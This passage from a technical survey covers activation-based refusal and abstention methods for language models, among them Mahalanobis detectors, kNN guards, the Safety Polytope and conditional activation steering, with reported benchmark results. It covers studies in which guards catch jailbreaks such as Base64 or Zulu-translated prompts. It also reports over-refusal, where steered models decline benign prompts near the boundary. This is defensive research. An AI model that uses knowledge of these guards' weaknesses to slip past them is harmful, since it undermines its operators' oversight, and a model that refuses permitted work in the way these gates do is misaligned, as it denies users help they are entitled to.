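where $\mu_1$ is the centroid of the harmful prompts and $\mu_0$ that of the safe ones. The terms in $h^2$ cancel, so at any one layer the points equally far from both centroids form a flat surface. Euclidean distance also gives a flat surface, with a different tilt. The improvement at the last layer therefore comes from a better-chosen direction and not from a curved boundary.

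In the two-dimensional example, suppose the other queries have their centroid at (0, 0) and the same spread as the river questions. Comparing a query's Mahalanobis distances to the two centroids then gives exactly the half-space above 2, which catches B. A fixed limit on the distance from the river centroid misses B. Papers that use "Mahalanobis distance" can mean either rule.

The right radius for an absolute limit also depends on the number of dimensions. If river questions follow a normal distribution, a Mahalanobis radius of 2 encloses about 86% of them in two dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical river question lies about 64 from its own centroid, so a radius of 2 would enclose almost none of them. Designers therefore set the radius from measured distances.

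### Estimating the spread from few examples

A covariance matrix for hidden states of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million separate entries, while an operator might have only 50 river questions to estimate them from. With $n$ examples, the matrix can capture spread in at most $n-1$ independent directions. The measured spread is zero in the remaining directions, so the Mahalanobis formula would have to divide by zero.

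The pseudoinverse, a common workaround, ignores directions with no measured spread. Suppose the operator's only river questions lie at (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0). They don't vary in the second coordinate, so the pseudoinverse ignores it and gives query B, at (4, 1.5), a distance of 0.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested better estimates. One of them, called shrinkage, mixes the measured covariance $\Sigma_m$ with a matrix that has the same spread in every direction:

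$$\Sigma=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_m+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_m)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_m)/d$ is the average variance over all coordinates, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With the three river questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the variances become 2.53 and 0.13. The distances are then 1.9 for query A and 4.1 for query B, so a radius of 2 again includes A and excludes B.

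The experiments involved chatbots that should recognise requests outside the intents (purposes) they know. Talur and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 model with hidden states of 768 numbers, on five examples per intent. When they estimated the covariance matrix from 60 examples, the AUROC on the ROSTD dataset was 0.85. When they estimated it from 30,000 examples with the same model, the AUROC rose to 0.99, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. The hidden states therefore already separated requests within the known intents from those outside them, and the poor covariance estimate had lowered the score.

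Shrinkage recovered much of the loss without extra data. In five-example tests, it raised AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94 on the ROSTD dataset and from 0.77 to 0.90 on the SNIPS dataset. Keeping each coordinate's variance but ignoring the correlations between coordinates did about as well. Shrinkage no longer helped on a dataset with 150 intents, where ten examples of each gave 1,500 in total.

These numbers may not apply to a chat model. RoBERTa had been fine-tuned to separate the intents, whereas a detector for rivers has to use the chat model's activations as they are already arranged, in several times as many dimensions. More direct evidence comes from Chrabąszcz and colleagues, whose detector reached competitive accuracy from about 1,000 labelled prompts, using one covariance matrix for both classes and a correction similar to shrinkage.

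### A zone outside every known class

A rule that only compares a query's distances to two classes must assign every query to one of them. Adding a maximum distance allows a third outcome, in which the query resembles neither class. With centroids at (4, 0) for rivers and (0, 0) for other queries, query B is at a Mahalanobis distance of 3 from the rivers centroid and 3.6 from the other. Comparing the distances assigns B to rivers, but a limit of 2 places it outside both classes. A deny-list system could answer such a query, while an allow-list system could decline it.

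Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, used this rule to find new kinds of jailbreak. They trained GPT-2, a small older model, as a separate guard that reads prompts before the main model. They averaged its hidden states over the tokens and computed centroids for safe and unsafe prompts, with a shared covariance. A prompt counts as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearer centroid exceeds a threshold. The guard then trains on the unfamiliar prompts to learn to block similar attacks.

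The threshold was the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances. On 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 ordinary prompts, the detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%. That works out to about 33 ordinary prompts flagged by mistake, or 3.5%, although the threshold should have flagged only 1%. One likely reason is that the training prompts lie unusually close to centroids computed from them. Using the distances of held-out prompts instead would give a more accurate threshold.

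The test was also fairly easy. The jailbreaks included program code, Base64-encoded text and translations into Zulu, all very different from the short training prompts. Yang and colleagues had also trained the guard to separate ordinary prompts from about 17,000 other jailbreaks. An ocean question would differ much less from river questions, but a harmless question in Zulu would probably also look unfamiliar.

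An allow-list can also work without examples of what to refuse. In *Conversational Context Classification* (2026), a one-class support vector machine learns a compact region around the hidden states of permitted conversation, and the researchers then tune its threshold. Such regions become less reliable as the list of permitted subjects grows. When Talur and colleagues increased the number of known intents from 3 to 20, the distance from an outside request to the nearest centroid fell by 20%, so a distance limit that worked for the short list would let more outside requests through.

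### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't assume the boundary has a particular shape. It stores labelled examples and scores a query by the labels of the nearest ones, giving closer examples more weight. Suppose the three examples nearest to query B are an allowed query at distance 0.5, another allowed query at distance 1 and a river question at distance 1. Their weights are 2, 1 and 1, so the score for rivers is 1/4, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 answers the query. An operator who wants B refused can add river questions near it without retraining.

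*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) presents a guardrail of this kind for unsafe and off-topic prompts. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes how it works. The system stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts and reads the last token's hidden state at nine layers. At each layer, it rescales the coordinates to equal spread, finds the 13 nearest examples by cosine distance and takes their weighted vote. It then averages the nine votes, giving more weight to layers where the two stored classes are further apart relative to their spread. The system also precedes each prompt with an instruction to classify it, so the hidden states partly reflect the model's own judgement.

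The main weakness is that the stored examples must resemble the queries in every respect that affects the distance. Ronchetti tested the effect of length, using the Aegis 2.0 prompts and two models of about 4 billion parameters. With stored examples of at most 256 tokens, the AUROC averaged 0.742 on prompts of similar length but only 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Storing a second set of longer examples raised the AUROC on the long prompts to 0.722. Scoring the hidden state at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it further, to 0.828.

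However, a small separate text encoder did better on the long prompts. It read only the first 256 tokens and reached 0.785 with the short examples and 0.894 with the longer ones, so an operator may not need the chat model's hidden states for some subjects. On a different task, checking whether an answer agreed with a source text, the encoder was no better than guessing.

Some designs store examples of only one class. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) stores only harmful queries, because these form a tight cluster while benign queries scatter widely. The system flags a query if its average distance to the nearest stored queries is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers resample the stored distances many times, take a chosen quantile of each sample and use the median of the results. The system measures distances between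 probabilities of the model's first output token, but the same rule would work with hidden states.

### The Safety Polytope

A single half-space that covers several barred categories can also cover harmless queries. Suppose an operator bans rivers, centred on (4, 0), and a second subject centred on (−2, 4). Any half-space that contains both centroids also contains their midpoint, (1, 2), even if queries there are harmless. With two half-spaces, the system can decline a query if its first coordinate is above 2 or its second is above 2.5, which allows the query at (1, 2). The permitted queries then lie inside a convex polytope, a region with flat faces, or facets.

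Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, developed a system called the Safety Polytope that learns such facets from texts labelled only as safe or unsafe. It starts from the hidden state of a text's last token at one layer. A small network, the concept encoder, converts this into a vector $f$ of 16,384 features, and a penalty keeps most of them near zero. The text counts as safe if it satisfies every one of $K$ conditions:

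$$\varphi_k\cdot f\le\xi_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

Training adjusts the encoder, the facet directions $\varphi_k$ and the thresholds $\xi_k$ together. The main part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\kappa+\varphi_k\cdot f-\xi_k\big]_+\;+\;\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\kappa-\varphi_z\cdot f+\xi_z\big]_+$$

where $[a]_+$ is $a$ if positive and 0 otherwise. A safe text adds nothing to the loss once it is inside every facet by a margin $\kappa$. An unsafe text only has to be outside one facet, $z$, by the same margin.

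The algorithm first assigns each unsafe text to the facet it violates most. If a few facets collect too many texts, the algorithm moves some of those texts to other facets they also violate. The algorithm can therefore divide the unsafe texts among the facets even though the labels don't distinguish between kinds of harm.

Chen and colleagues tested whether different facets capture different kinds of harm, using BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 harm categories. They trained 50 facets without the category labels, then measured how closely each facet's violations tracked each category. With the concept encoder, facets with strong links tended to track single categories. Without it, one facet tracked eight. In a separate test on texts about child abuse, the researchers hid individual words and measured how much each facet's output changed. One facet responded most to words about kidnapping and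 another to words about bullying.

The evidence suggests that facets specialise, but it is imprecise. The researchers scaled the scores so that each category's best facet scored 1, which hides how strong the links are in absolute terms. Many facets also rarely activated. Extra facets improved accuracy on BeaverTails only modestly, from 76.8% with one facet to 82.5% with 40 in Ministral 8B, and gains levelled off at around 30 facets.

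As a classifier on Llama 2 7B, the polytope was 91.2% accurate, compared with 97.3% for an ordinary neural network of similar size. Its advantage was in correcting unsafe hidden states. Chen and colleagues moved these states back inside the polytope, which cut the success rate of attacks on the model from 12.9% to 0.3%.

Chen and colleagues' simpler variant is more relevant to abstention. It replaces the model's next word with "Sorry" whenever a hidden state falls outside the learned boundary. This blocked most attacks but lowered Ministral's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 63.4% to 28.5%. The other two models lost less than two points. Chen and colleagues attribute Ministral's drop to refusals of reasonable requests. The training texts were responses to attack prompts, so the boundary may have been learned without any text resembling an exam question.

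Because the polytope of permitted queries is convex, every point between two permitted queries is also permitted. A system therefore could not permit questions about lakes and oceans while refusing questions about rivers that lay directly between them. The operator could instead put the refused category inside the polytope and refuse only queries that satisfy all of its conditions.

### Two facets per category

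In July 2026, Uehara, Imai and colleagues revised the method in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*. They trained a separate set of facets for each kind of harm and replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder must reconstruct the hidden state from its features, so it keeps information that a classifier alone might discard. They also grouped the unsafe examples into clusters and, at the start of training, pointed each facet towards one cluster instead of in a random direction.

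With random starting directions, the best number of facets for Qwen2-1.5B ranged from 5 to 25 depending on the category. With the autoencoder, two facets worked best for 10 of the 14 categories. On the larger Qwen3.5-9B, two worked best for 12 of the 13 categories with results. Accuracy on that model ranged from 94.9% for misinformation to 99.0% for drugs and weapons.

The autoencoder made the detector simpler, but there is little sign that it improved accuracy. On Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy averaged over the categories was 86.8% with the autoencoder and 88.4% with random directions and more facets. For child abuse it fell from 93.1% to 83.3%. On Qwen3.5-9B, Uehara and colleagues did not search for the best number of facets with random directions, and clustering did almost as well without the autoencoder as with it. The high accuracy on that model is probably due more to its size than to the autoencoder.

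The claim that two facets are optimal is also questionable. The researchers chose the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which measures how well clusters are separated and is undefined for a single cluster, so two was the lowest number they could select. The tests with random directions also started at two, so one half-space per category might have worked just as well.

Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, note that other studies disagree about whether autoencoder features help classifiers at all. In their own tests, which labelled each word of a response with one of seven business topics, detectors using raw hidden states had to be several times larger to match those using autoencoder features.

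Uehara and colleagues also tried replacing each facet with a cone. A cone has a tip $a$, an axis $\hat\varphi$ of length 1 and an opening angle $\alpha$, and the system declines a query with features $z$ if

$$(z-a)\cdot\hat\varphi>\lVert z-a\rVert\cos\alpha$$

In the two-dimensional example, a cone with its tip at (2, 0) opens along the first coordinate. Query A lies on the cone's axis and query B is 37° away from it, so a cone with a half-angle of 30° contains only A. At 90° the cone becomes the half-space where the first coordinate is above 2, which contains both queries. The cosine test in conditional activation steering also defines a cone, with its tip at the origin.

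When the researchers trained one detector on all 14 categories together, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and flat facets reached 94.0%. They attribute the lower figure to facet vectors of very unequal length, which the cone version rescales automatically. The shape may therefore contribute little. A quarter of the cones widened to 90° during training, which made them half-spaces. In tests on Qwen2-1.5B, cylinders did not beat the flat facets in any category.

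All these accuracy figures come from English test examples drawn from the same dataset as the training examples. On a separate set of 482 prompts, adding the flat-facet detector to Qwen2-1.5B raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% but lowered the share of helpful prompts answered from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### Choosing the layer and the threshold

A boundary of any shape must be drawn in the activations of a chosen layer, and no single layer suits all models. In the tests by Uehara and colleagues, accuracy varied by about 3 points between layers and about 8 between models. Later layers were clearly better in Qwen2-1.5B, less clearly in the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, and not at all in the version without instruction tuning.

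Detectors can also combine layers, as Yunis and colleagues' probe does. Chrabąszcz and colleagues learn a weight for each layer, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Their detector relied mostly on middle layers in Mistral and final layers in OLMo 2. In both models, it worked best with a small number of layers.

The threshold sets the trade-off between missed river questions and wrongly declined ocean questions. An operator willing to decline 5% of ocean questions can score 200 that were not used in training and set the threshold so that ten of them score above it. With so few questions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The layer and threshold will also fit chance features of those 200 questions to some extent, so the operator should measure the final error rate on a third set.

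When Chrabąszcz and colleagues used their detector to trigger a fixed refusal, the share of harmful prompts that drew harmful responses from Llama fell from 36.2% to 15.5%. But the share of benign prompts it refused rose from 2.5% to 5.9%.

Held-out questions from the same source as the training questions can still give a misleading result. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares the usual practice of holding out random prompts with holding out an entire dataset. Across five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, classifiers scored 12.5 points lower on average when the entire dataset was held out, with drops ranging from 3.4 to 22.2 points. On two collections of plainly harmful requests, the scores were 90.8% and 42.8%, a gap the researchers attribute largely to formatting and style. An operator who collects river and ocean questions from a quiz site should therefore set the threshold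 on questions from another source, preferably real users.

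## Refusing at run time with conditional activation steering

Once a detector flags a query, the system still has to refuse it, either by printing a fixed reply or by making the model write the refusal. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in September 2024, makes the model write it. CAST adds a refusal vector to the hidden states while the model writes, but only if the query matches a condition vector that represents the target category. The model's weights stay the same, so an operator can bar a new subject without retraining.

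### Extracting the two vectors

Lee and colleagues built the refusal vector from 100 instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary requests. They followed each instruction with 100 typical refusal openings and 100 helpful openings, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the opening only. Both halves of a pair contain the same instruction, so the contrast comes from refusing or complying, not from the subject of the request.

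For a condition vector, the contrast is between prompts in the target category and prompts outside it, and the average covers the whole prompt. The remaining steps are the same for both vectors. At each layer, the researchers subtract the overall mean $\mu$ from every averaged hidden state and compute the first principal component, the direction in which the centred points vary most:

$$c=\operatorname{PC}_1\{h_i^{+}-\mu,\;h_i^{-}-\mu\}$$

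Here $h_i^{+}$ comes from an example inside the category and $h_i^{-}$ from one outside it.

Unlike a difference of two means, a principal component doesn't depend on the labels. In the earlier example, the first coordinate was 4 for a factual question and 0 for a poem, and the second was 1 for rivers and 0 for anything else. With equal numbers of river questions, river poems, other questions and other poems, the difference between the means is (0, 1), the direction for subject. The first principal component is (1, 0), the direction for form, because the points spread four times as far that way. CAST therefore needs examples that are balanced and that vary more by subject than by anything else.

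### Choosing the settings

To decide how to test the condition, a grid search then tries a range of thresholds and both directions of comparison at each layer in the first half of the model. It keeps the combination of layer, threshold and direction with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. Lee and colleagues chose the layers and strength of the refusal vector by hand. They could replicate most of their experiments within an hour, and the search took most of that time.

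With these settings fixed, the update at each steered layer is

$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha\,v,\qquad s=\cos\big(\bar h,\ \operatorname{proj}_c\bar h\big)$$

where $v$ is the refusal vector for that layer, $\alpha$ its strength, and $\bar h$ the average hidden state of the prompt at the layer where the test takes place. The function $f$ is the gate. It equals 1 if the score $s$ is on the chosen side of the threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, so a query that fails the test passes through the model unchanged.

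### The shape of the refused region

The score compares a hidden state with its own projection onto the condition vector, which is

$$\operatorname{proj}_c h=\frac{c\cdot h}{c\cdot c}\,c$$

The dot product of $h$ with this projection is $(c\cdot h)^2/(c\cdot c)$, and the length of the projection is $|c\cdot h|/\lVert c\rVert$. The cosine is therefore

$$\frac{(c\cdot h)^2/(c\cdot c)}{\lVert h\rVert\,|c\cdot h|/\lVert c\rVert}=\frac{|c\cdot h|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}=|\cos(h,c)|$$

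The score is the absolute value of the cosine between $h$ and $c$, so $h$ and $-h$ always score the same. Hidden states that score above the threshold form two cones that meet at the origin and open along $c$ and $-c$. If the grid search picks "less than", the model refuses queries whose hidden states lie outside both cones.

Members of a category can score low on their own condition vector because Lee and colleagues centre the hidden states when extracting $c$ but not when testing a query. Suppose river questions have a component of 1 along $c$, other queries have a component of 3, and all the hidden states have length 50. The scores are 0.02 and 0.06, so the right rule is to refuse below 0.04. The test can tell the groups apart only because all the hidden states share a component along $c$. Centring would remove this shared component and move the two values to −1 and 1, which would score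 the same because the test ignores sign.

For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, three of the paper's six conditions use "less than" and three use "greater than". The condition for harmful prompts is a score below 0.048 at layer 7. A cosine of 0.048 corresponds to an angle of about 87°, so the test separates hidden states that are all nearly perpendicular to the condition vector $c$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a hidden state unrelated to $c$ would typically score about 0.016, which falls in the refused region whatever the prompt's subject.

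In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, to each coordinate of the projection before taking the cosine. They say this makes the behaviour more predictable. It also makes the score depend on the length of the hidden state. The queries at (3, 2) and (6, 4) both had a cosine of 0.94 with the direction (0.6, 0.8), but with the extra step they score 0.978 and 0.981. The region is no longer an exact double cone, though it is still symmetric about the origin. The extra step has a negligible effect if the coordinates of the projection are much smaller than 1.

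### A gate for legal questions

In *CAST*, a demonstration for IBM's steering library, Lee, Padhi and colleagues make Hermes 2 Pro decline legal questions. They tried four legal requests, such as an analysis of employment contracts, and four everyday ones, such as a short story about a dog. The legal requests scored between 0.030 and 0.035, and the others between 0.039 and 0.042. The rule was to refuse any request scoring below 0.038, which correctly classified all eight requests.

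However, the margins are small, and eight clear cases make the gate look more accurate than it is. Its F1 score in the grid search was 0.829. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss about one legal prompt in six.

In the same demonstration, with the refusal vector always on, the model answered a request for a dialogue about cats with "User, I am a bot, but I can't ask you to do that." With the gate, its answers to all four everyday requests were the same as the unsteered model's. Its refusals of legal requests were uneven. In one, the model said it was not an attorney and could not give legal advice, while in another it claimed that the question required "human context". The refusal vector came from general refusals, so it makes the model decline but doesn't determine what reason the model gives.

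The code in IBM's *CAST* documentation tests the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the code adds the refusal vector at every later step. Testing once takes little compute, but it misses anything the model writes afterward. If the condition is meant to detect questions about rivers, a question about the geography of Egypt might not meet it, and the code wouldn't add the refusal vector even if the answer turned to the Nile.

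### Results on harmful prompts

The main test in the 2024 paper used a condition vector for harmful prompts in general. To build this vector, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 90 prompts for each of the 45 types of harm in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and contrasted these 4,050 prompts with Alpaca instructions. They then tested the system on 450 unseen harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 unseen harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

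| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
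| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

Constant steering makes the models refuse nearly everything, and the gate removes almost all mistaken refusals. For comparison, Llama 2 13B, which had extensive safety training, refused 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. CAST brought several models with weak safety training close to those rates.

The figures for Hermes 2 Pro also give a rough estimate of how often the gate opens. If it opens on a share $g$ of harmful prompts, regardless of whether the unsteered model would refuse them, then

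$$83.3 = 98.0\,g + 19.3\,(1-g)$$

and $g$ is about 81%. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives 1.5%. Most of the harmful prompts that Hermes still answered therefore got through because the gate stayed closed, and not because the refusal vector was too weak.

The way the researchers counted refusals makes the results look better than they would in use. A response counted as a refusal if a classifier labelled it a rejection or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "illegal", "consequences" and "harm". A model that complied with a harmful request but added a warning would therefore count as refusing, and a plain text search for "harm" would also match "pharmacy". The researchers applied the same rule to the unsteered models, so the increases in refusal are more reliable than the refusal rates themselves.

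The choice of harmless prompts matters more. Alpaca instructions, such as a request for a list of world religions, have little in common with requests to insult someone or plan a crime. A false-positive rate of 2.4% on such prompts is therefore weak evidence of how often the method would refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Separate categories and combined rules

Lee and colleagues also built condition vectors for five narrower categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health consultations. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,300 Alpaca prompts once per category, keeping the sentence structure. For example, a request for three adjectives that describe a day became a request for three aspects of copyright law in the legal category and three factors affecting digestion in the health category. Each category had 700 training prompts and 500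 test prompts. The examples outside each category were the 3,500 training prompts from the other four categories and the original Alpaca set.

This design reduces much of the problem of form, because the sets share sentence patterns and subject accounts for more of the difference between them. But the instructions to GPT-4o required every rewritten prompt to belong "explicitly and undeniably" to its category, so the test includes few borderline prompts, where a gate is most likely to fail.

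In Hermes 2 Pro, adding the refusal vector under one condition raised refusals mainly in that category. An operator can also join conditions with "or":

$$f=1\ \text{ if }\ s_{\text{hate}}>\theta_{\text{hate}}\ \text{ or }\ s_{\text{legal}}>\theta_{\text{legal}}$$

Each condition has its own layer, threshold and direction of comparison, so adding a new one doesn't change the existing ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, which already refused many requests about crime and hate, the researchers added conditions for legal and health questions, and the model still answered ordinary prompts.

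Combining conditions increases wrongful refusals, because a permitted query is refused if it triggers any one of them. If five conditions are each wrongly triggered by 3% of permitted queries, the combined rule refuses between 3% and 15% of those queries, depending on how much the mistakes overlap, and about 14% if the mistakes are independent. To keep wrongful refusals equally rare, an operator who bars many subjects needs a stricter threshold for each than one who bars a single subject.

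### Allowing one subject only

Reversing the comparison turns a deny-list into an allow-list. A health assistant can then refuse every query that does not meet the health condition, without needing a list of other subjects. Lee and colleagues tried this for each of the five categories. The restriction also held for four kinds of prompt not used to extract the vectors: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware.

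The same threshold rarely suits both uses, because reversing the comparison swaps the two kinds of error. A gate that opens on 81% of its category and 1.5% of other queries, as estimated for harmful prompts in Hermes, works as a cautious deny-list. Reversed, it would steer the model to refuse 98.5% of other queries, but also 19% of the queries the assistant is meant to answer. The operator would have to move the threshold to let more permitted queries through, which would also let through more off-topic ones.

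Restricting the model to one subject worked better when that subject was further in meaning from the others. The researchers measured this distance with a separate text encoder, as the average cosine distance between a category's training prompts and the test prompts of the other categories. The model refused more of the other categories' prompts when limited to hate speech than when limited to legal opinions, which was the less distinct category.

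The geometry would predict this, since a region can cover its own subject broadly only if no other subject lies close by. However, the correlation is based on five target categories. The measure of success, the increase in refusals of other subjects, also does not count permitted queries that the model declined. The finding suggests that the boundary will be hard to place for a legal assistant, whose users also ask about tax, employment and medical negligence.

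Lee and colleagues compared conditional steering with a prompt that told the model to answer one category and refuse the others. For most permitted categories, steering refused more of the queries about other subjects. That result is weak evidence about current models, because in *OffTopicEval*, Qwen-3 235B handled almost every permitted and off-topic query correctly with only a system prompt.

### Later tests of the gate

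CAST is now a common baseline, including in unlearning research. Vasisht and colleagues test a similar form of steering in SELECT. Two studies from 2026 suggest that CAST's results depend heavily on the model and on which harmless prompts are used.

In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied conditional activation steering to the same five categories in six models from the Llama and Gemma families. For crime planning in Llama 3.1 8B, it worked about as well as in the original paper, raising refusals of crime prompts from 42.2% to 81.8% and refusals of harmless prompts only from 1.2% to 1.8%.

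In other combinations, the model refused too few target prompts or too many harmless ones. The gate for sexual content in Llama 3.2 3B hardly opened, and the model refused only 9.8% of those prompts. With the gate for hate speech, Gemma 2 9B refused 90.2% of hate speech prompts but also 20.4% of harmless ones. With the gate for crime planning, Llama 3.2 1B refused 48.6% of harmless prompts. It refused the same share when steered without a gate, so the gate was probably open for every prompt.

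Kasliwal and colleagues were promoting a rival method that edits the model's weights, and they ran each experiment only once. They may have tuned CAST less carefully than its inventors, Lee and colleagues, would have. But an operator would face the same difficulty tuning it, and Lee and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive to its settings. The best thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmfulness condition in Zephyr.

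Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), who had no competing method to promote, tested the boundary harder in *PatchBench*. For each model, they collected 50 harmful prompts that it had answered without steering. For each prompt, they generated 19 variants with the same intent, plus ten benign neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the structure of the harmful request but asked for something innocent, and five used its key words in a harmless or informational question. The table gives percentages before and after CAST, and the last column gives the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

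| Model | Harmful prompts and variants refused | Benign neighbours answered | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 → 82.5 | 98.6 → 82.4 | −3.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 → 67.5 | 99.2 → 91.4 | −1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 → 81.5 | 97.1 → 70.8 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 58.5 | 98.8 → 76.8 | −0.52 |

CAST raised Llama's refusal rate on benign neighbours, which lie close to the refusal boundary, from 3% to 29%. The model's MMLU score hardly changed because exam questions lie far from that boundary, so an operator who checked only general ability would have missed the extra refusals.

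Canesse and colleagues also separated the two kinds of neighbour, and found that Llama's mistakes were mostly on prompts that shared the structure of a harmful request, while Gemma's were mostly on prompts that shared its words. Both results fit the earlier evidence that a hidden state reflects a query's form and vocabulary as well as its subject. The effect might be smaller for a subject such as rivers, because a barred question about rivers and a permitted one about oceans differ in their key word, whereas a benign question about weapons shares its vocabulary with a harmful one.

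### Stored examples instead of one direction

A single condition vector represents a category as one line through the origin, which loses information if the category forms several clusters, such as factual questions about rivers and requests for river poems. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, replaced the vector with stored examples. Their method, K-CAST, finds the nearest examples by cosine similarity and gives each an equal vote.

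The task was logic, not refusal. Models had to judge whether a short argument was formally valid, and they tended to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Adding a steering vector $\Delta$ made the models more accurate on invalid arguments, and subtracting it made them more accurate on valid ones. The vote therefore sets the sign of the steering instead of switching it on or off:

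$$h' = h-\hat y\,\alpha\,\Delta,\qquad \hat y=\operatorname{sign}\sum_{i\in N_k}y_i$$

where $N_k$ is the set of neighbours and $y_i$ is 1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one.

Valentino and colleagues used 2,400 arguments for training and 2,400 for testing. They applied the method to two models that no fixed amount of steering had improved. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 77.8% without steering, 81.0% with an adapted form of CAST and 92.6% with K-CAST. In Qwen 2.5 3B, K-CAST left accuracy unchanged at 85.3% and CAST raised it to 85.9%. Both methods reduced Qwen's bias towards believable conclusions, but CAST reduced it more.

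The improvement in Llama is large, but the vote predicts whether the argument is valid, which is what the model is being asked. Much of the improvement may come from passing a good classifier's verdict to the model. That is an advantage for abstention, where the gate only has to pass on a verdict. The experiment suggests that stored examples can make a better gate than one direction in some models, but it gives no false-positive rate for refusals.

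### Steering only some coordinates

CAST adds the whole refusal vector once the gate opens, including in coordinates that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two further gates that decide which coordinates to change. With $g(h)$ as the original gate, their update is

$$h' = h+\alpha\,g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}}\odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big)\odot v$$

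where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Both $m$ vectors contain only zeros and ones, and a coordinate changes only if both have a one there.

The first, $m^{\text{sep}}$, is fixed in advance. It keeps a coordinate if its values alone separate examples of unwanted behaviour from examples of wanted behaviour. With 700 examples of each, the AUROC must be below about 0.39 or above about 0.61, which would almost never happen by chance.

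The second, $m^{\text{post}}$, changes at every step of the answer. For each coordinate, the researchers fit one normal distribution to the unwanted examples and one to the wanted examples, and steer that coordinate only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted distribution. If the unwanted examples average 2 in some coordinate and the wanted ones average 0, with equal spread, a value of 1.5 triggers steering and 0.5 does not.

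Fereidouni and colleagues tested the method on reducing toxic text and on stopping models from mentioning concepts such as football or clouds. They combined it with CAST and with DSAS, a 2025 method in which a probe's output sets the steering strength. The table gives the percentage of continuations that were toxic at the steering strength that worked best without raising perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering MMLU performance by more than 3%.

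| Model and original gate | Unsteered | Original gate | With GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, CAST | 6.52 | 3.70 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, DSAS | 6.52 | 3.52 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, CAST | 6.42 | 3.56 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, DSAS | 6.42 | 4.06 | 2.32 |

The gains on concepts were smaller in Qwen than in Gemma. With CAST alone, Gemma mentioned the unwanted concept 65% as often as before, and GAPS lowered that to 49%. In Qwen, the figures were 67% with CAST alone and 61% with GAPS. Most of the improvement came from the second gate, which outperformed the first in seven of the eight combinations of model, method and task.

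GAPS makes steering less damaging, which could help with the broken sentences that a strong refusal vector sometimes produces. It would probably do little to prevent mistaken refusals. In a system that refuses river questions, answering is the unwanted behaviour and refusing is the wanted one. If the original gate opens by mistake on an ocean question, the model is about to answer, so the relevant coordinates look like the unwanted behaviour and GAPS steers them towards refusal.

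## Redirecting the representations of refused queries

Conditional activation steering makes a model refuse by adding a refusal vector to a flagged query's hidden states. Other methods redirect the hidden states of barred material. Circuit breakers push them away from their original positions, LUNAR moves them to a region that leads the model to say it cannot answer, and GUARD-IT rotates them away from the barred content. Circuit breakers and LUNAR retrain part of the model, while GUARD-IT acts at run time. Circuit breakers were meant to stop harmful output, and the other two were meant for unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data.

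### Circuit breakers

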